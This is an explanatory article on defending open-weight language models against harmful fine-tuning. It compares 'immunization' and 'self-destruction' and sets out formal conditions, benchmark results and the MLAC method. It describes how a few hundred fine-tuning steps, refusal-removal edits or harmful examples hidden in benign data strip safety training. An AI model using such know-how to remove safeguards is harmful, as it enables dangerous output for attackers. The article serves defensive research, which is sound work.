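# Immunization against harmful fine-tuning, and how it differs from making a model self-destruct

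## Harmful fine-tuning and the two names for a defence

Harmful fine-tuning is the further training of a safety-trained language model on data that teaches it to produce harmful output. The problem is most serious for models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns a prompt into text, because anyone who has the weights can continue training the model. Since 2022, researchers have looked for ways to prepare a model before release so that such training fails or requires too many resources. They have called this kind of defence both "self-destruction" and "immunization". The choice of name bears on the practical question of what should be left of a model after someone has trained it to do harm.

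### How a little training undoes safety training

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments. Each training step compares the model's prediction with the real text, computes an error (the loss) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a much smaller set of examples, chosen to fit the model to a purpose such as summarising medical notes, and the procedure is the same whatever the purpose.

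Safety training is largely fine-tuning too. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or train it towards the kinds of answers that people rated higher. The model then declines to explain, for example, how to make a poison. But it learns to refuse only after pretraining, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point to evidence that knowledge is hard to remove from a model once it is there. Someone who wants the harmful answers back therefore has little to teach the model and mostly needs to undo its habit of refusing. According to the same survey, dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo standard safety fine-tuning.

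In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B, a safety-trained model from Meta with seven billion weights, on 1,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a public research dataset. Each run lasted 250 steps with four pairs per step, so the model saw every pair once. They tried five learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, and repeated the experiment twenty times with different random seeds.

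The harmfulness score comes from a classifier that rates answers to harmful questions the model was not trained on. GPT-4o also judged whether the answers contained anything harmful, because such classifiers tend to react to words like "yes" and "sure". General ability is the average score on four standard multiple-choice tests.

| Learning rate | Harmfulness, classifier (%) | Harmfulness, GPT-4o (%) | General ability (%) |
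|---|---|---|---|
| Before harmful fine-tuning | 5.0 | 1.0 | 51.6 |
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 44.7 | 51.7 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 71.0 | 50.6 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 77.0 | 49.7 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 74.0 | 49.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 76.0 | 50.2 |

The harmfulness score rises from 5.0 to between 47 and 80, while general ability never drops by more than two points. Only the gentlest setting gives variable results, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points across the twenty runs. Multiple-choice tests are a narrow measure of ability, but on this evidence the attacker sacrifices almost none of the model's general ability. Wang and colleagues set out to change the last column with a defence that makes general ability fall when harmfulness would otherwise rise.

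Harmful examples do not have to be the majority either. When Wang and colleagues mixed harmful pairs into ordinary instruction data, one harmful example in five raised the undefended model's score to 76.6, about as high as wholly harmful data had. Ordinary data alone left the score at 5.0, but researchers have seen other common, harmless datasets weaken safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists the accidental loss of safeguards as a separate risk. Depending on the data, a customer with no bad intentions may end up with an unsafe model.

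### Downloaded weights and fine-tuning services

The defender is whoever prepares the model before release and decides what counts as harm. The defender's options depend on who runs the training.

If the weights are available for download, the attacker runs the fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, call this the white-box setting and include stolen weights in it. The attacker can alter the model's architecture, the loss and the code that produces the answers, and can easily switch off any filter the developer ships with the model. The defender can therefore act only before release. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it serves from its own computers, and went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone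 to encourage self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the company trains and hosts the resulting model without releasing its weights. The company can defend the model by inspecting the data, removing suspicious examples, mixing in safety examples, monitoring the outputs and closing the account. Rosati and colleagues call this the black-box setting and note that it allows interventions that take far fewer resources than any defence built into the weights.

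*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and co-authors used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. It concludes that restricting open weights leaves the deeper weakness untouched. This is right about where the weakness lies, since fine-tuning does the damage whether or not the weights are published. Publishing them does limit the remedy, however. A company can fix a vulnerability in its own service the day after finding it, but it can do nothing about copies of weights it has already published. Data checks on a service may not be enough, though. Casper and colleagues describe reliably detecting disguised harmful data as an open problem, and the one-in-five result above suggests how much ordinary data an attacker could use to hide harmful examples.

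### The training budget and the defender's idea of harm

Rosati and colleagues write the attack as a minimisation problem:

$$\theta[t^*] = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\theta[t],\; t \le T}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D_{\text{harmful}}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M_{\theta[t]}(X),\, Y\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model and $\theta[t]$ are its weights after $t$ training steps. The dataset $D_{\text{harmful}}$ contains prompts $X$ with the answers $Y$ that the attacker wants, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The attacker looks for the weights that best reproduce those answers on average, within a training budget of $T$ steps.

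The framework assumes that this budget is too small to train a comparable model from scratch. An attacker who could do that would not need the released model, so no preparation of its weights would stop them. Rosati and colleagues leave such attackers to compute governance, meaning rules about who may obtain very large amounts of computing power. For everyone else, the budget makes it possible to replace the vague question of whether a model is safe to release with the measurable question of how many steps of harmful fine-tuning it takes to make the model harmful.

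The number of fine-tuning steps a defence withstands means little without knowing what those steps cost. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make the attack onerous. They estimate that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. It is also unclear whether a shortage of harmful data would slow attackers down, and Rosati and colleagues assume that the attacker has enough. But Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models require serious hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. A thousand steps on a model of seven billion weights cost far less than on one a hundred times larger, so a defence that looks weak on the small models used in most published experiments might give more protection on large ones.

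Without the subscript "harmful", the formula describes ordinary fine-tuning, and nothing in the mathematics marks a dataset as bad. In Rosati and colleagues' framework, the defender decides which data count as harmful, collects examples of them to prepare the model, and sets the level of harmfulness at which the defence has failed. Rosati and colleagues concede that any such definition of harm is contentious and may prioritise harm to some groups over harm to others.

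In February 2024 they searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found 267 models under the keyword "uncensored", 43 under "toxic" and 21 under "evil". Many were for fiction, role-play or research. They found none explicitly trained for fraud or other crime. A defender who follows a typical company usage policy would class most of this as harmful fine-tuning, though many of the people doing it would not expect that label.

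### How exposed current models are

Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 models from which users have removed the refusals by one particular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that the Financial Times used the method on Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without special hardware. The software's developer claims, by his own count, more than 3,500 altered models and 13 million downloads.

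These figures are good evidence that demand is high and that ordinary safety training is easy to undo, but they do not measure harmful fine-tuning. The method edits the weights directly and uses no harmful training data, while Rosati and colleagues restrict their framework to supervised fine-tuning (training on example prompts and answers) and exclude model editing. A model that resisted harmful fine-tuning perfectly might still be vulnerable to an edit.

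Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten open-weight model families and found no mention of training the models to resist tampering. They covered the most downloaded family that each of ten leading organisations released between January and October 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The documentation for six of the ten mentions some selection of training data with safety in mind. Casper and colleagues caution that an omission does not prove that the developer did nothing, but a developer with a working defence would have little reason to hide it.

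Only gpt-oss came with a published test of what hostile training could do to it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. The result still fell short of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. The test helped OpenAI estimate how bad the worst case was likely to be, but did not make that worst case harder to reach.

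The evidence is less complete for releases after October 2025. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which accompanies the open-weight model Inkling, emphasizes safety testing and staged release, and treats separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence as a research problem. Z.AI, whose GLM-4.5 was among the ten families in the survey, has since co-written the framework by Tse and colleagues. Under that framework, developers should set more conservative capability thresholds for concern when releasing open weights, because they can do so little after release.

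Weak results probably explain much of the gap. Developers of defences often report that a model withstands thousands of harmful examples, but Casper and colleagues report that even the best defences last several hundred steps when other teams attack them. Incentives matter too. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes model-level protections as early-stage and says they may go unused unless somebody rewards developers for adopting them. As far as the public record shows, both "self-destruction" and "immunization" still refer to research prototypes.

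### Where the names come from

"Self-destructing models" is the older name. It comes from *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which appeared as a preprint in 2022 and at a conference on AI, ethics and society in August 2023. Henderson and colleagues reviewed existing ways of keeping models out of the wrong hands, such as export controls, licences and restricted access, and observed that most of them stop being effective once the weights are circulating. Meta's first Llama model, for example, leaked even though Meta had shared it only with approved applicants. Henderson and colleagues wanted a last layer of defence inside the weights, for when everyone has them. They took the name from mechanisms that stop an adversary from using a captured tool, but their proposal was milder than the name suggests. The model would give an attacker no head start on one harmful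 task and would still work for the tasks its makers intended.

Rosati and colleagues followed with the term "immunization" in 2024. Just as a vaccine prepares the body for a germ it has not yet met, the defender uses a sample of harmful data to prepare the weights for future harmful training. Their paper defines immunization by four formal conditions, one of which is optional.

Its authors explain their choice of word in a single sentence of Appendix B.2, in a review of earlier defences, just after crediting Henderson and colleagues with the only other proof of concept for downloadable weights. They prefer "immunization" to "self-destruction" as a framing for two reasons, which they label (A) and (B):

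- (A) Some defenders "may want to preserve the ability to train towards harmless ends".
- (B) The authors "may require the model to continue to work after harmful training", whereas a model that self-destructs is, on their reading, no longer capable of any task.

Both reasons are hedged. Reason (A) is about what some defenders may want, and other defenders may not care whether anyone can train the model further. Reason (B) is that the authors may require a working model, which doesn't mean they always will. Neither reason is that self-destruction fails to protect. "Self-destruct" in (B) also means something harsher than anything Henderson and colleagues had built. Language models designed to lose their general ability under harmful fine-tuning arrived only in 2025, from Wang and colleagues and a few other groups working at the same time.

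## What immunization requires of a model

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, by Rosati and colleagues, defines a model as immunized against a set of harmful data, $D_{\text{harmful}}$, if it meets conditions of resistance, stability and generalization when someone trains it on that data. A fourth condition, trainability, is optional.

The conditions use two functions. The function $f$ measures harmfulness, for instance as the share of answers that a classifier flags, so higher is worse. The function $g$ measures ability at harmless tasks, for instance as accuracy on a test, so higher is better. $M$ is the undefended model and $M^*$ the defended one. As in the formula for the attack, $\theta[t]$ denotes the weights, so $\theta[0]$ are the weights at release.

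### Resistance

The defender first sets a threshold $\phi$, the highest harmfulness they are willing to accept. Strong resistance means that the model never exceeds it:

$$\forall t \in T:\quad f\big(M^*_{\theta[t]},\, D_{\text{harmful}}\big) \le \phi$$

Strong resistance requires harmfulness to stay at or below $\phi$ after any number of training steps $t$ in the budget $T$. Rosati and colleagues intend this as protection against an attacker with unlimited steps, so $T$ is unbounded. Because an experiment can only test a finite number of steps, they expect that showing strong resistance will need a mathematical proof.

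The condition must hold for "any number of steps" because an attacker can stop training at any point. The first version of *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* required only that harmfulness end up below $\phi$ as $t$ goes to infinity, so a model that was very harmful at step 300 and harmless again by step 10,000 would have passed.

Weak resistance is the more practical aim. The model may become harmful eventually, but only after more steps than the attacker can afford. The published formula is $\max_t f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi$, which is confusing, because taken literally it limits the highest harmfulness over all steps and so amounts to strong resistance again. The accompanying text makes the intention clear, and one can write it as

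$$t_{\max} = \max\big\{\,t : f(M^*_{\theta[s]},\, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi \ \text{ for all } s \le t\,\big\}$$

Here $t_{\max}$ is the last step before the model first crosses the threshold. The defender tries to make it as large as possible, and the defence holds if $t_{\max}$ is at least the attacker's budget.

Rosati and colleagues consider two ways of setting $\phi$. The strict threshold is the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack, which would be 5.0 on the classifier's scale for the Llama-2 model in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The loose threshold requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended model after a successful attack. In the same experiment, any score below about 78 would pass. Rosati and colleagues don't regard meeting the loose threshold as a real defence, but think it can give researchers a first goal on difficult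 datasets.

The choice of threshold can change which of two defences looks better. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared their defence, BECON, with an earlier one, RepNoise. They trained defended versions of Llama-2-7B on purely harmful data from BeaverTails. The scores below are the percentage of answers that a classifier flagged as harmful, and an epoch is one pass through the harmful data.

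| Defence | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BECON | 1.00 | 3.43 | 27.47 | 50.21 | 52.50 |
| RepNoise | 13.02 | 16.31 | 15.74 | 43.35 | 55.79 |

With $\phi = 5$, BECON lasts for at least 10 epochs, while RepNoise has failed by epoch 5. With $\phi = 20$, RepNoise lasts for at least 20 epochs, while BECON fails between epochs 10 and 20. Neither method would count as strongly resistant under either threshold. Nguyen and colleagues describe BECON as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

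An attacker can vary the learning rate as well as the number of steps. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, RepNoise scored 9.63 at a learning rate of 0.00005 and 54.51 at 0.0001. Someone who had tested only the lower rate would have thought the defence solid. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend trying many learning rates, from one too low for the model to learn anything to one "high enough to ruin stability". They also want researchers to design attacks as an opponent who knows how the defence works would.

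### Stability and generalization

Resistance alone is not enough, because a model that produces only noise is resistant but useless. Suppose the defender replaces all the weights with random numbers. The model's answers then contain no usable instructions, so $f$ is close to zero. Harmful fine-tuning won't raise $f$ much, since the framework assumes that the attacker lacks the resources to train a comparable model from scratch.

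Stability rules this out:

$$g\big(M_{\theta[0]},\, D_{\text{ref}}\big) \approx g\big(M^*_{\theta[0]},\, D_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$D_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference set of harmless tasks, and both models are at step 0. At release, then, the defended model must be about as good at these tasks as the undefended one. Rosati and colleagues recommend using several standard ability tests and checking that the defence hasn't made the model more biased or easier to trick with hostile prompts.

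Real defences do fail this condition. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways and rated the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1. One was a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the developers of a defence called TAR. Judged by harmfulness alone, TAR was a modest success, lowering the worst score from any attack by 0.12, but it also made the model much less capable. Before any attack, the TAR model correctly answered only about 18% of the questions on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning, while the undefended model correctly answered about 45%. Some of the difference came from formatting, because the TAR model often gave an answer without the letter that the test asked for, but its score rose only to 24% when a language model graded the answers by content.

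Generalization is necessary because the attacker won't use the defender's examples. Take two sets of harmful data with no examples in common, $D_{\text{harm}}$ and $D'_{\text{harm}}$. The defender prepares the model with the first set and the attacker trains it on the second. The resistance condition must still hold:

$$f\big(M^*_{\theta[t]},\, D'_{\text{harm}}\big) \le \phi$$

This must hold at every step for strong resistance and up to the attacker's budget for weak resistance. Rosati and colleagues describe the requirement in words, and the formula substitutes the new dataset into their resistance condition.

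They distinguish generalization within one kind of harm from generalization across kinds. To test the first, the defender and the attacker might both use toxic text, but with different examples. To test the second, the defender might prepare the model with toxic text and the attacker might train it to answer dangerous questions. A test of intermediate difficulty would leave one topic, such as animal abuse, out of the defender's question-and-answer data and use that topic for the attack. They consider it an open question how much protection can realistically carry over between kinds of harm. Nguyen and colleagues concede that BECON may protect less well when the attacker's data differ substantially from the data used to prepare the model.

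### Trainability

The optional condition compares how well the two models learn something harmless:

$$\min_{\theta}\, g\big(M^*_{\theta[t_1]},\, D_{\text{ok}}\big) \approx \min_{\theta}\, g\big(M_{\theta[t_2]},\, D_{\text{ok}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon$$

$D_{\text{ok}}$ is any harmless dataset. The defended model trains on it for $t_1$ steps and the undefended model for $t_2$ steps, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference between $t_1$ and $t_2$ that the defender tolerates. The minimum makes sense if $g$ is a loss, but if $g$ is an accuracy, as in the stability condition, it should be a maximum.

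The defended model has to reach about the same performance as the undefended model in about the same number of training steps. If the undefended model reaches 80% accuracy in 500 steps and the defended one needs 5,000, the defended model fails, even though it eventually reaches 80%. The task also has to be one that both models do badly before training, because otherwise a model that can no longer learn might pass by keeping its starting score. Rosati and colleagues suggest tasks with an unusual output format, such as turning a sentence about a video game into a structured record.

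"Immunization against Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks" makes trainability, the ability to learn from further harmless training, optional because a defence can protect a model without it. A model that learns nothing from further training does not learn harmful behaviour from it either. The paper still recommends trainability for its commercial and research value, and because people who only want harmless training might otherwise undo the defence.

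The first version of the paper calls models without trainability "unadaptable models" and raises the possibility that only these models can be strongly resistant. If so, a defender who wants trainability would have to settle for weak resistance, and requiring trainability in the definition would have excluded every strongly resistant model.

### A model that breaks later

Suppose a model works normally at release and learns harmless tasks as well as any other model. When someone trains it on harmful data, it loses all its abilities and produces only strings of disconnected words. This is what Rosati and colleagues mean by self-destruction in their reason (B).

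A model that breaks down into disconnected words when fine-tuned on harmful data can satisfy all four conditions. It is resistant because disconnected words are not harmful. It is stable because stability concerns only step 0, when the model still works. Generalization holds as long as unfamiliar harmful data also trigger the breakdown, and trainability concerns only harmless data. The model therefore meets the formal definition of immunization, even though the authors chose that word to exclude this behaviour.

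The mismatch arises because neither reason for preferring the word "immunization" became a requirement, so a defence can meet every requirement without addressing either one. Reason (A), that some defenders want to keep harmless training possible, became the trainability condition, which is optional. Reason (B), that the model may have to keep working after harmful training, did not become a condition.

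The formula for stability does not include reason (B), because it compares the models only at step 0. Rosati and colleagues do introduce stability by explaining that people should be able to continue using the defended model, and they assume in their advice about learning rates that a model can lose stability during an attack. But they use that loss to mark where a series of tests can end, and do not count it against the defence.

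Later work has not settled whether an immunized model must stay useful after an attack. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) noted that the field still lacked a precise definition of an immunized model. They describe it as a model that is hard to fine-tune on harmful tasks and stays useful on others, but do not specify whether the second condition applies after an attack. In their tests of open-weight attacks, Nguyen and colleagues follow the protocols of both earlier papers. They measure harmfulness after harmful training, ability at release and accuracy after harmless training, so a defence that broke the model during harmful training could do well on all three.

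Hossain and colleagues do measure general ability after an attack, but they use it to decide whether the attack counts. In their main comparison, an attack counts only if the model's MMLU-Pro score falls by no more than a tenth of its starting value, because a broken model is unlikely to be much help to an attacker. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but it means that a defence would do well if every harmful training run that removed the refusals also broke the model. Under reason (B), that loss of ability would be a failure of the defence.

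### The missing condition

The following condition would turn reason (B) into a requirement. It is an addition to Rosati and colleagues' framework, written in their notation, and does not come from any of these papers:

$$\forall t \le T:\quad g\big(M^*_{\theta[t]},\, D_{\text{ref}}\big) \;\ge\; g\big(M_{\theta[t]},\, D_{\text{ref}}\big) - \delta$$

Here $\theta[t]$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps of harmful training. The defended and undefended models are trained on the same data, in the same order and at the same learning rate. The margin $\delta$ is the loss of harmless ability that the defender will tolerate, in the units of $g$. To count as useful after harmful training, the defended model must, at every step within the budget, perform no more than $\delta$ worse on harmless tasks than the undefended model does after the same number of harmful steps.

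Comparing the defended model with an undefended one at the same step of harmful training isolates the extra damage caused by the defence. Comparing the defended model with itself at release does not, because harmful training can damage even a model that has no defence. In one of Hossain and colleagues' attacks, which they had tuned for harmfulness without regard to ability, the undefended model Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. If a defended version had fallen by the same amount, comparing it with its release score would wrongly attribute those 41 points of damage to the defence, when the attack alone had caused them.

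The condition applies at every step because neither the defender nor a later user knows when the attacker will stop. A model that breaks at step 50 and partly recovers by step 500 is still useless in between. The condition is one-sided because it is fine for the defended model to keep more of its harmless ability than the undefended one. At $t = 0$, the defended model can start out no more than $\delta$ worse, which covers the part of stability that most defenders care about.

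If an attack ruins both models, the defended model passes the comparison, but the result is uninformative. Testers therefore need to publish the undefended model's score too, and to include attacks that leave the undefended model working. The margin is useful for milder attacks, because harmful question-and-answer pairs can also teach a model to answer clearly and in the right format. A defended model that learns nothing from them may score slightly lower than the undefended model without having broken.

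### Four readings

In practice, a tester can separate the cases with four measurements on the defended model and the same four on the undefended one:

- harmless performance at release
- harmless performance after harmless training
- harmless performance after harmful training
- harmfulness after harmful training

The harmful data should be new to the defender, so that the results also test generalization.

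The numbers in the next table are invented. The columns for release and for harmful training show the percentage of everyday questions that each model answers correctly in its own words, so gibberish scores close to zero. The column for harmless training shows accuracy on a new task, where every model starts at 20%. Each training run lasts 500 steps. The defender accepts harmfulness up to $\phi = 10$ and a loss of up to $\delta = 5$ points.

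| Model (invented numbers) | Harmless performance at release (%) | New task after harmless training (%) | Harmless performance after harmful training (%) | Harmfulness after harmful training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 60 | 80 | 57 | 78 |
| Immunized | 59 | 78 | 56 | 6 |
| Collapsing | 59 | 79 | 4 | 3 |
| Untrainable | 60 | 22 | 60 | 5 |

Judged by harmfulness alone, the collapsing model is the best of the four, and the immunized model is the worst of the three with a defence. Performance at release does not distinguish the models. Harmless training identifies the untrainable model, which gains two points from it, compared with sixty for the undefended model. The collapsing model can be identified only by its harmless performance after harmful training. The undefended model scores 57 on that measure, so with a margin of five points a defended model needs at least 52. The immunized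 model scores 56 and the collapsing model scores 4.

The untrainable model keeps all its ability because no training affects it. It fully satisfies reason (B) but does not satisfy reason (A) at all, while the collapsing model does the reverse. The two reasons are therefore independent, so a defender can want either without the other.

Now suppose the attacker raises the learning rate until the undefended model falls to 20 after harmful training and the immunized one to 18. The immunized model has lost 41 points since release, but it still passes because the undefended model has lost 40, so the defence accounts for very little of the damage.

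Nguyen and colleagues' tests of BECON provide real values for three of the four measurements. At release, the defended model scored 45.1% on MMLU, an older knowledge test, against 45.7% for the undefended model. Its scores on two other ability tests were about four points lower, and its score on a truthfulness test was almost four points higher. After harmless training, the defended model was level with the undefended one at judging the tone of film reviews and about four points better at sorting news articles, but it scored 16.0% against 18.2% on school mathematics. Harmfulness depends on the length of the attack, as the earlier table shows.

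The closest they come to measuring harmless performance after harmful training is a test of a fine-tuning service in which up to a quarter of the customer's data was harmful. When a quarter was harmful, the BECON model reached 15.6% on the mathematics task and a model with ordinary safety training reached 10.5%. This is mildly encouraging, but the other three quarters of the data were teaching the model that same task. Purely harmful data would not teach it, so the result is only weak evidence of how much of the model's other abilities would remain after training on such data.

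### Refusal and gibberish

A harmfulness score measures the harm in an answer, so a polite refusal, an empty reply and the same word repeated a hundred times all score low. A defended model that scores 3 after harmful training might therefore have kept its safety training, or it might have lost the ability to write a sentence. Rosati and colleagues ran into this problem in their own small trial.

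A model that writes well enough can still get a low harmfulness score because it lacks skill. Before any attack, Hossain and colleagues gave the base version of Mistral-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, a harmfulness score of 0.31, while the version with that training scored 0.64. After reading sample answers, they concluded that the base model was probably just bad at doing what people asked. Similarly, after their malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and one with about thirteen times as many weights averaged 0.84. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model's harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

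They could see this because the grader they used, StrongREJECT, rates refusal, specificity and convincingness separately. It counts an articulate refusal as a refusal, whereas it counts gibberish as a non-refusal that gets a low overall score for being neither specific nor convincing. Judged by the refusal rating, TAR had some real effect, since the TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

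Harmless questions are a useful second check. If a model answers them well after harmful training and its harmfulness is still low, it has not collapsed. It might still produce nonsense whenever a question is harmful, which average scores on harmless tests would not reveal. Hossain and colleagues also read ten answers from each of several models before and after an attack, and sorted them into groups that included refusals, incoherent replies and empty ones. Ten answers are too few for a reliable percentage but enough to notice that a model has stopped making sense.

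## What "self-destructing" has meant

Researchers have used "self-destructing" for two different defences. Henderson and colleagues used it for task blocking, their term for denying an attacker a head start on one harmful task. For Rosati and colleagues, it meant collapse, in which a model loses all ability after harmful training. A model can have either property without the other, so an objection to collapse may not apply to task blocking.

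### Task blocking

A model pretrained on a great deal of text needs less data and computing to learn a new task than one that starts from random weights. Someone who wants to sort short biographies by profession needs far fewer labelled examples with the pretrained model, and a government that wants to identify dissidents from their writing benefits in the same way. Task blocking removes this advantage for the harmful task only, so that an adversary, as Henderson and colleagues put it, "would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model".

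They measure the saving in data as follows:

$$\mathcal{E}^{\,n}_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big)$$

$\theta$ are the released weights and $\theta^r$ are random ones. $D_n$ is a set of $n$ examples of the harmful task, and $\mathcal{M}$ is performance on that task, where higher is better. The attacker can try any fine-tuning procedure $f$ from a set $\mathcal{F}$, for example the same training at several learning rates. The maximum counts only their best attempt, and a larger $\mathcal{F}$ represents an attacker with more resources. The measure is the best result from the released model minus the best result from a random one, with the same examples and the same amount of tuning, and is ideally zero or less.

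Suppose an attacker has 50 examples and tries three learning rates. An ordinary pretrained model reaches 71%, 80% and 77% accuracy, and a random network reaches 58%, 62% and 60%. The head start is the difference between their best results, 80 − 62 = 18 points. The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts of data and adds a blocked model. All the numbers are invented.

| Examples of the harmful task | Random network, best (%) | Ordinary model, best (%) | Head start | Blocked model, best (%) | Head start |
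|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 68 | 13 | 54 | −1 |
| 50 | 62 | 80 | 18 | 64 | 2 |
| 200 | 74 | 88 | 14 | 72 | −2 |
| Average | | | 15 | | −0.3 |

Henderson and colleagues average over the different amounts of data, and by that measure the blocked model in the example passes, although the average obscures its small head start at 50 examples. The blocked model also reaches 72% when the attacker has 200 examples, because a randomly initialized network could have learned that much from them. Task blocking removes the benefit of pretraining but doesn't protect against a task that is easy to learn from scratch.

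For attackers with plenty of data, Henderson and colleagues define a second measure, the computing saved:

$$\mathcal{E}^{\,p}_{\text{compute}}(\theta) = C(\mathcal{F}, \theta^r, p) - C(\mathcal{F}, \theta, p)$$

$C$ is the amount of resources needed to reach performance $p$, measured in training steps or any other unit. If a randomly initialized network needs 10,000 steps to reach 80% and the released model needs 500, the attacker saves 9,500 steps. The paper left this measure for future work, but it is close to the training budget in Rosati and colleagues' framework. If a released model saved no computing, an attacker without enough computing to train a comparable model from scratch would also lack enough to train the released one for harmful use.

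Neither formula includes any harmless task. A network of pure noise would score zero on both, so Henderson and colleagues also require the model to perform about as well as an ordinary pretrained one on a set of desired tasks. They assume that the defender can name the harmful task in advance and has data for it.

### Rehearsing the attack

Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), prepares the weights by repeatedly simulating the attack. It treats the model as a body, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and a head, a small final layer that turns those numbers into a label. The desired task has one head and the harmful task another, and both use the same body. Each round goes as follows:

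1. The defender draws a fine-tuning procedure at random from a set meant to resemble the attacker's options, and draws batches of harmful and desired examples.
2. In the inner loop, a copy of the body and the harmful head train on the harmful task for $K$ steps, as they would in a real attack.
3. The defender measures the loss on fresh harmful examples after each of the $K$ steps. A low loss means that the simulated attack is succeeding.
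4. The defender measures the loss on the desired task with the original body, which has not been through the simulated attack.
5. In the outer loop, the defender adjusts the original body so that the desired loss falls and the harmful losses from step 3 rise.
6. The defender improves the simulated attacker, by adjusting the harmful head and its learning rate so that the next attack works better, and also updates the desired head.

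The fifth step is the core of the method. With $\ell^d$ for the desired loss, $\ell^h_k$ for the harmful loss after $k$ simulated steps and $\eta$ for the learning rate, the update is

$$\tilde\theta \leftarrow \tilde\theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \Big( \ell^d - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^h_k \Big)$$

The minus sign inside the brackets makes the defence work against the attacker. The update changes the weights from which an attack starts, according to how well the attack went several steps later. This is meta-learning, which researchers more often use to find starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. Henderson and colleagues use it to find weights from which one task is hard to learn. In their picture of the blocked model, small steps towards the desired task lead downhill to a good solution, while small steps towards the harmful task stop in a shallow dip. An attacker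 could get out of the dip by resetting part of the network, but would lose some of the pretraining that made the model worth taking.

If the defender only raised the harmful loss, the easiest solution would be to ruin the model's body altogether. Henderson and colleagues include the desired loss to "prevent unlearning of the entire network", so they were trying to avoid collapse, at least in the model they would release.

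With two possible labels, the defender can also raise the harmful loss by making the model consistently wrong, but this gives no protection because an attacker could swap the labels. Henderson and colleagues therefore fit a small correction to the simulated attacker's outputs before measuring the harmful loss. The correction undoes any such swap, so encoding the answer in reverse in the model's body no longer raises the loss.

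### The biography experiment

Henderson and colleagues tested the method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. They wanted the model to remain able to identify professions but give an attacker no help in identifying gender. They chose these tasks partly for convenience, since bias researchers already used the dataset, but they note that automatically detecting which group a person belongs to could do serious harm in a country that persecutes minorities.

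With the original biographies, a randomly initialized network learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, presumably by using the pronouns, so pretraining could add almost nothing. To make the task harder, "Self-Destructing Models" replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their", and then ran MLAC for 50,000 steps.

Each simulated adversary received a limited number of gender-labelled biographies and 50 tuning trials, in which an automatic search varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of steps and the layers to freeze. The search picked the trial that scored best on the full evaluation set. A real attacker with little data could not do this, so the test favoured the attacker. Henderson and colleagues repeated the search six times with different random seeds and subsets of the data.

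The blocked model learned gender almost exactly as poorly as a random network, whatever the number of examples. An older method, adversarial censoring, made no visible difference. It removes gender information from the body as it stands, without simulating any fine-tuning, and is equivalent to MLAC with $K = 0$ and no correction for swapped labels. With $K = 16$, the result was already close to random, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps. This is the experiment's best evidence that simulating fine-tuning matters, and that a defender need not simulate an attack at full length. The correction for swapped labels helped only modestly.

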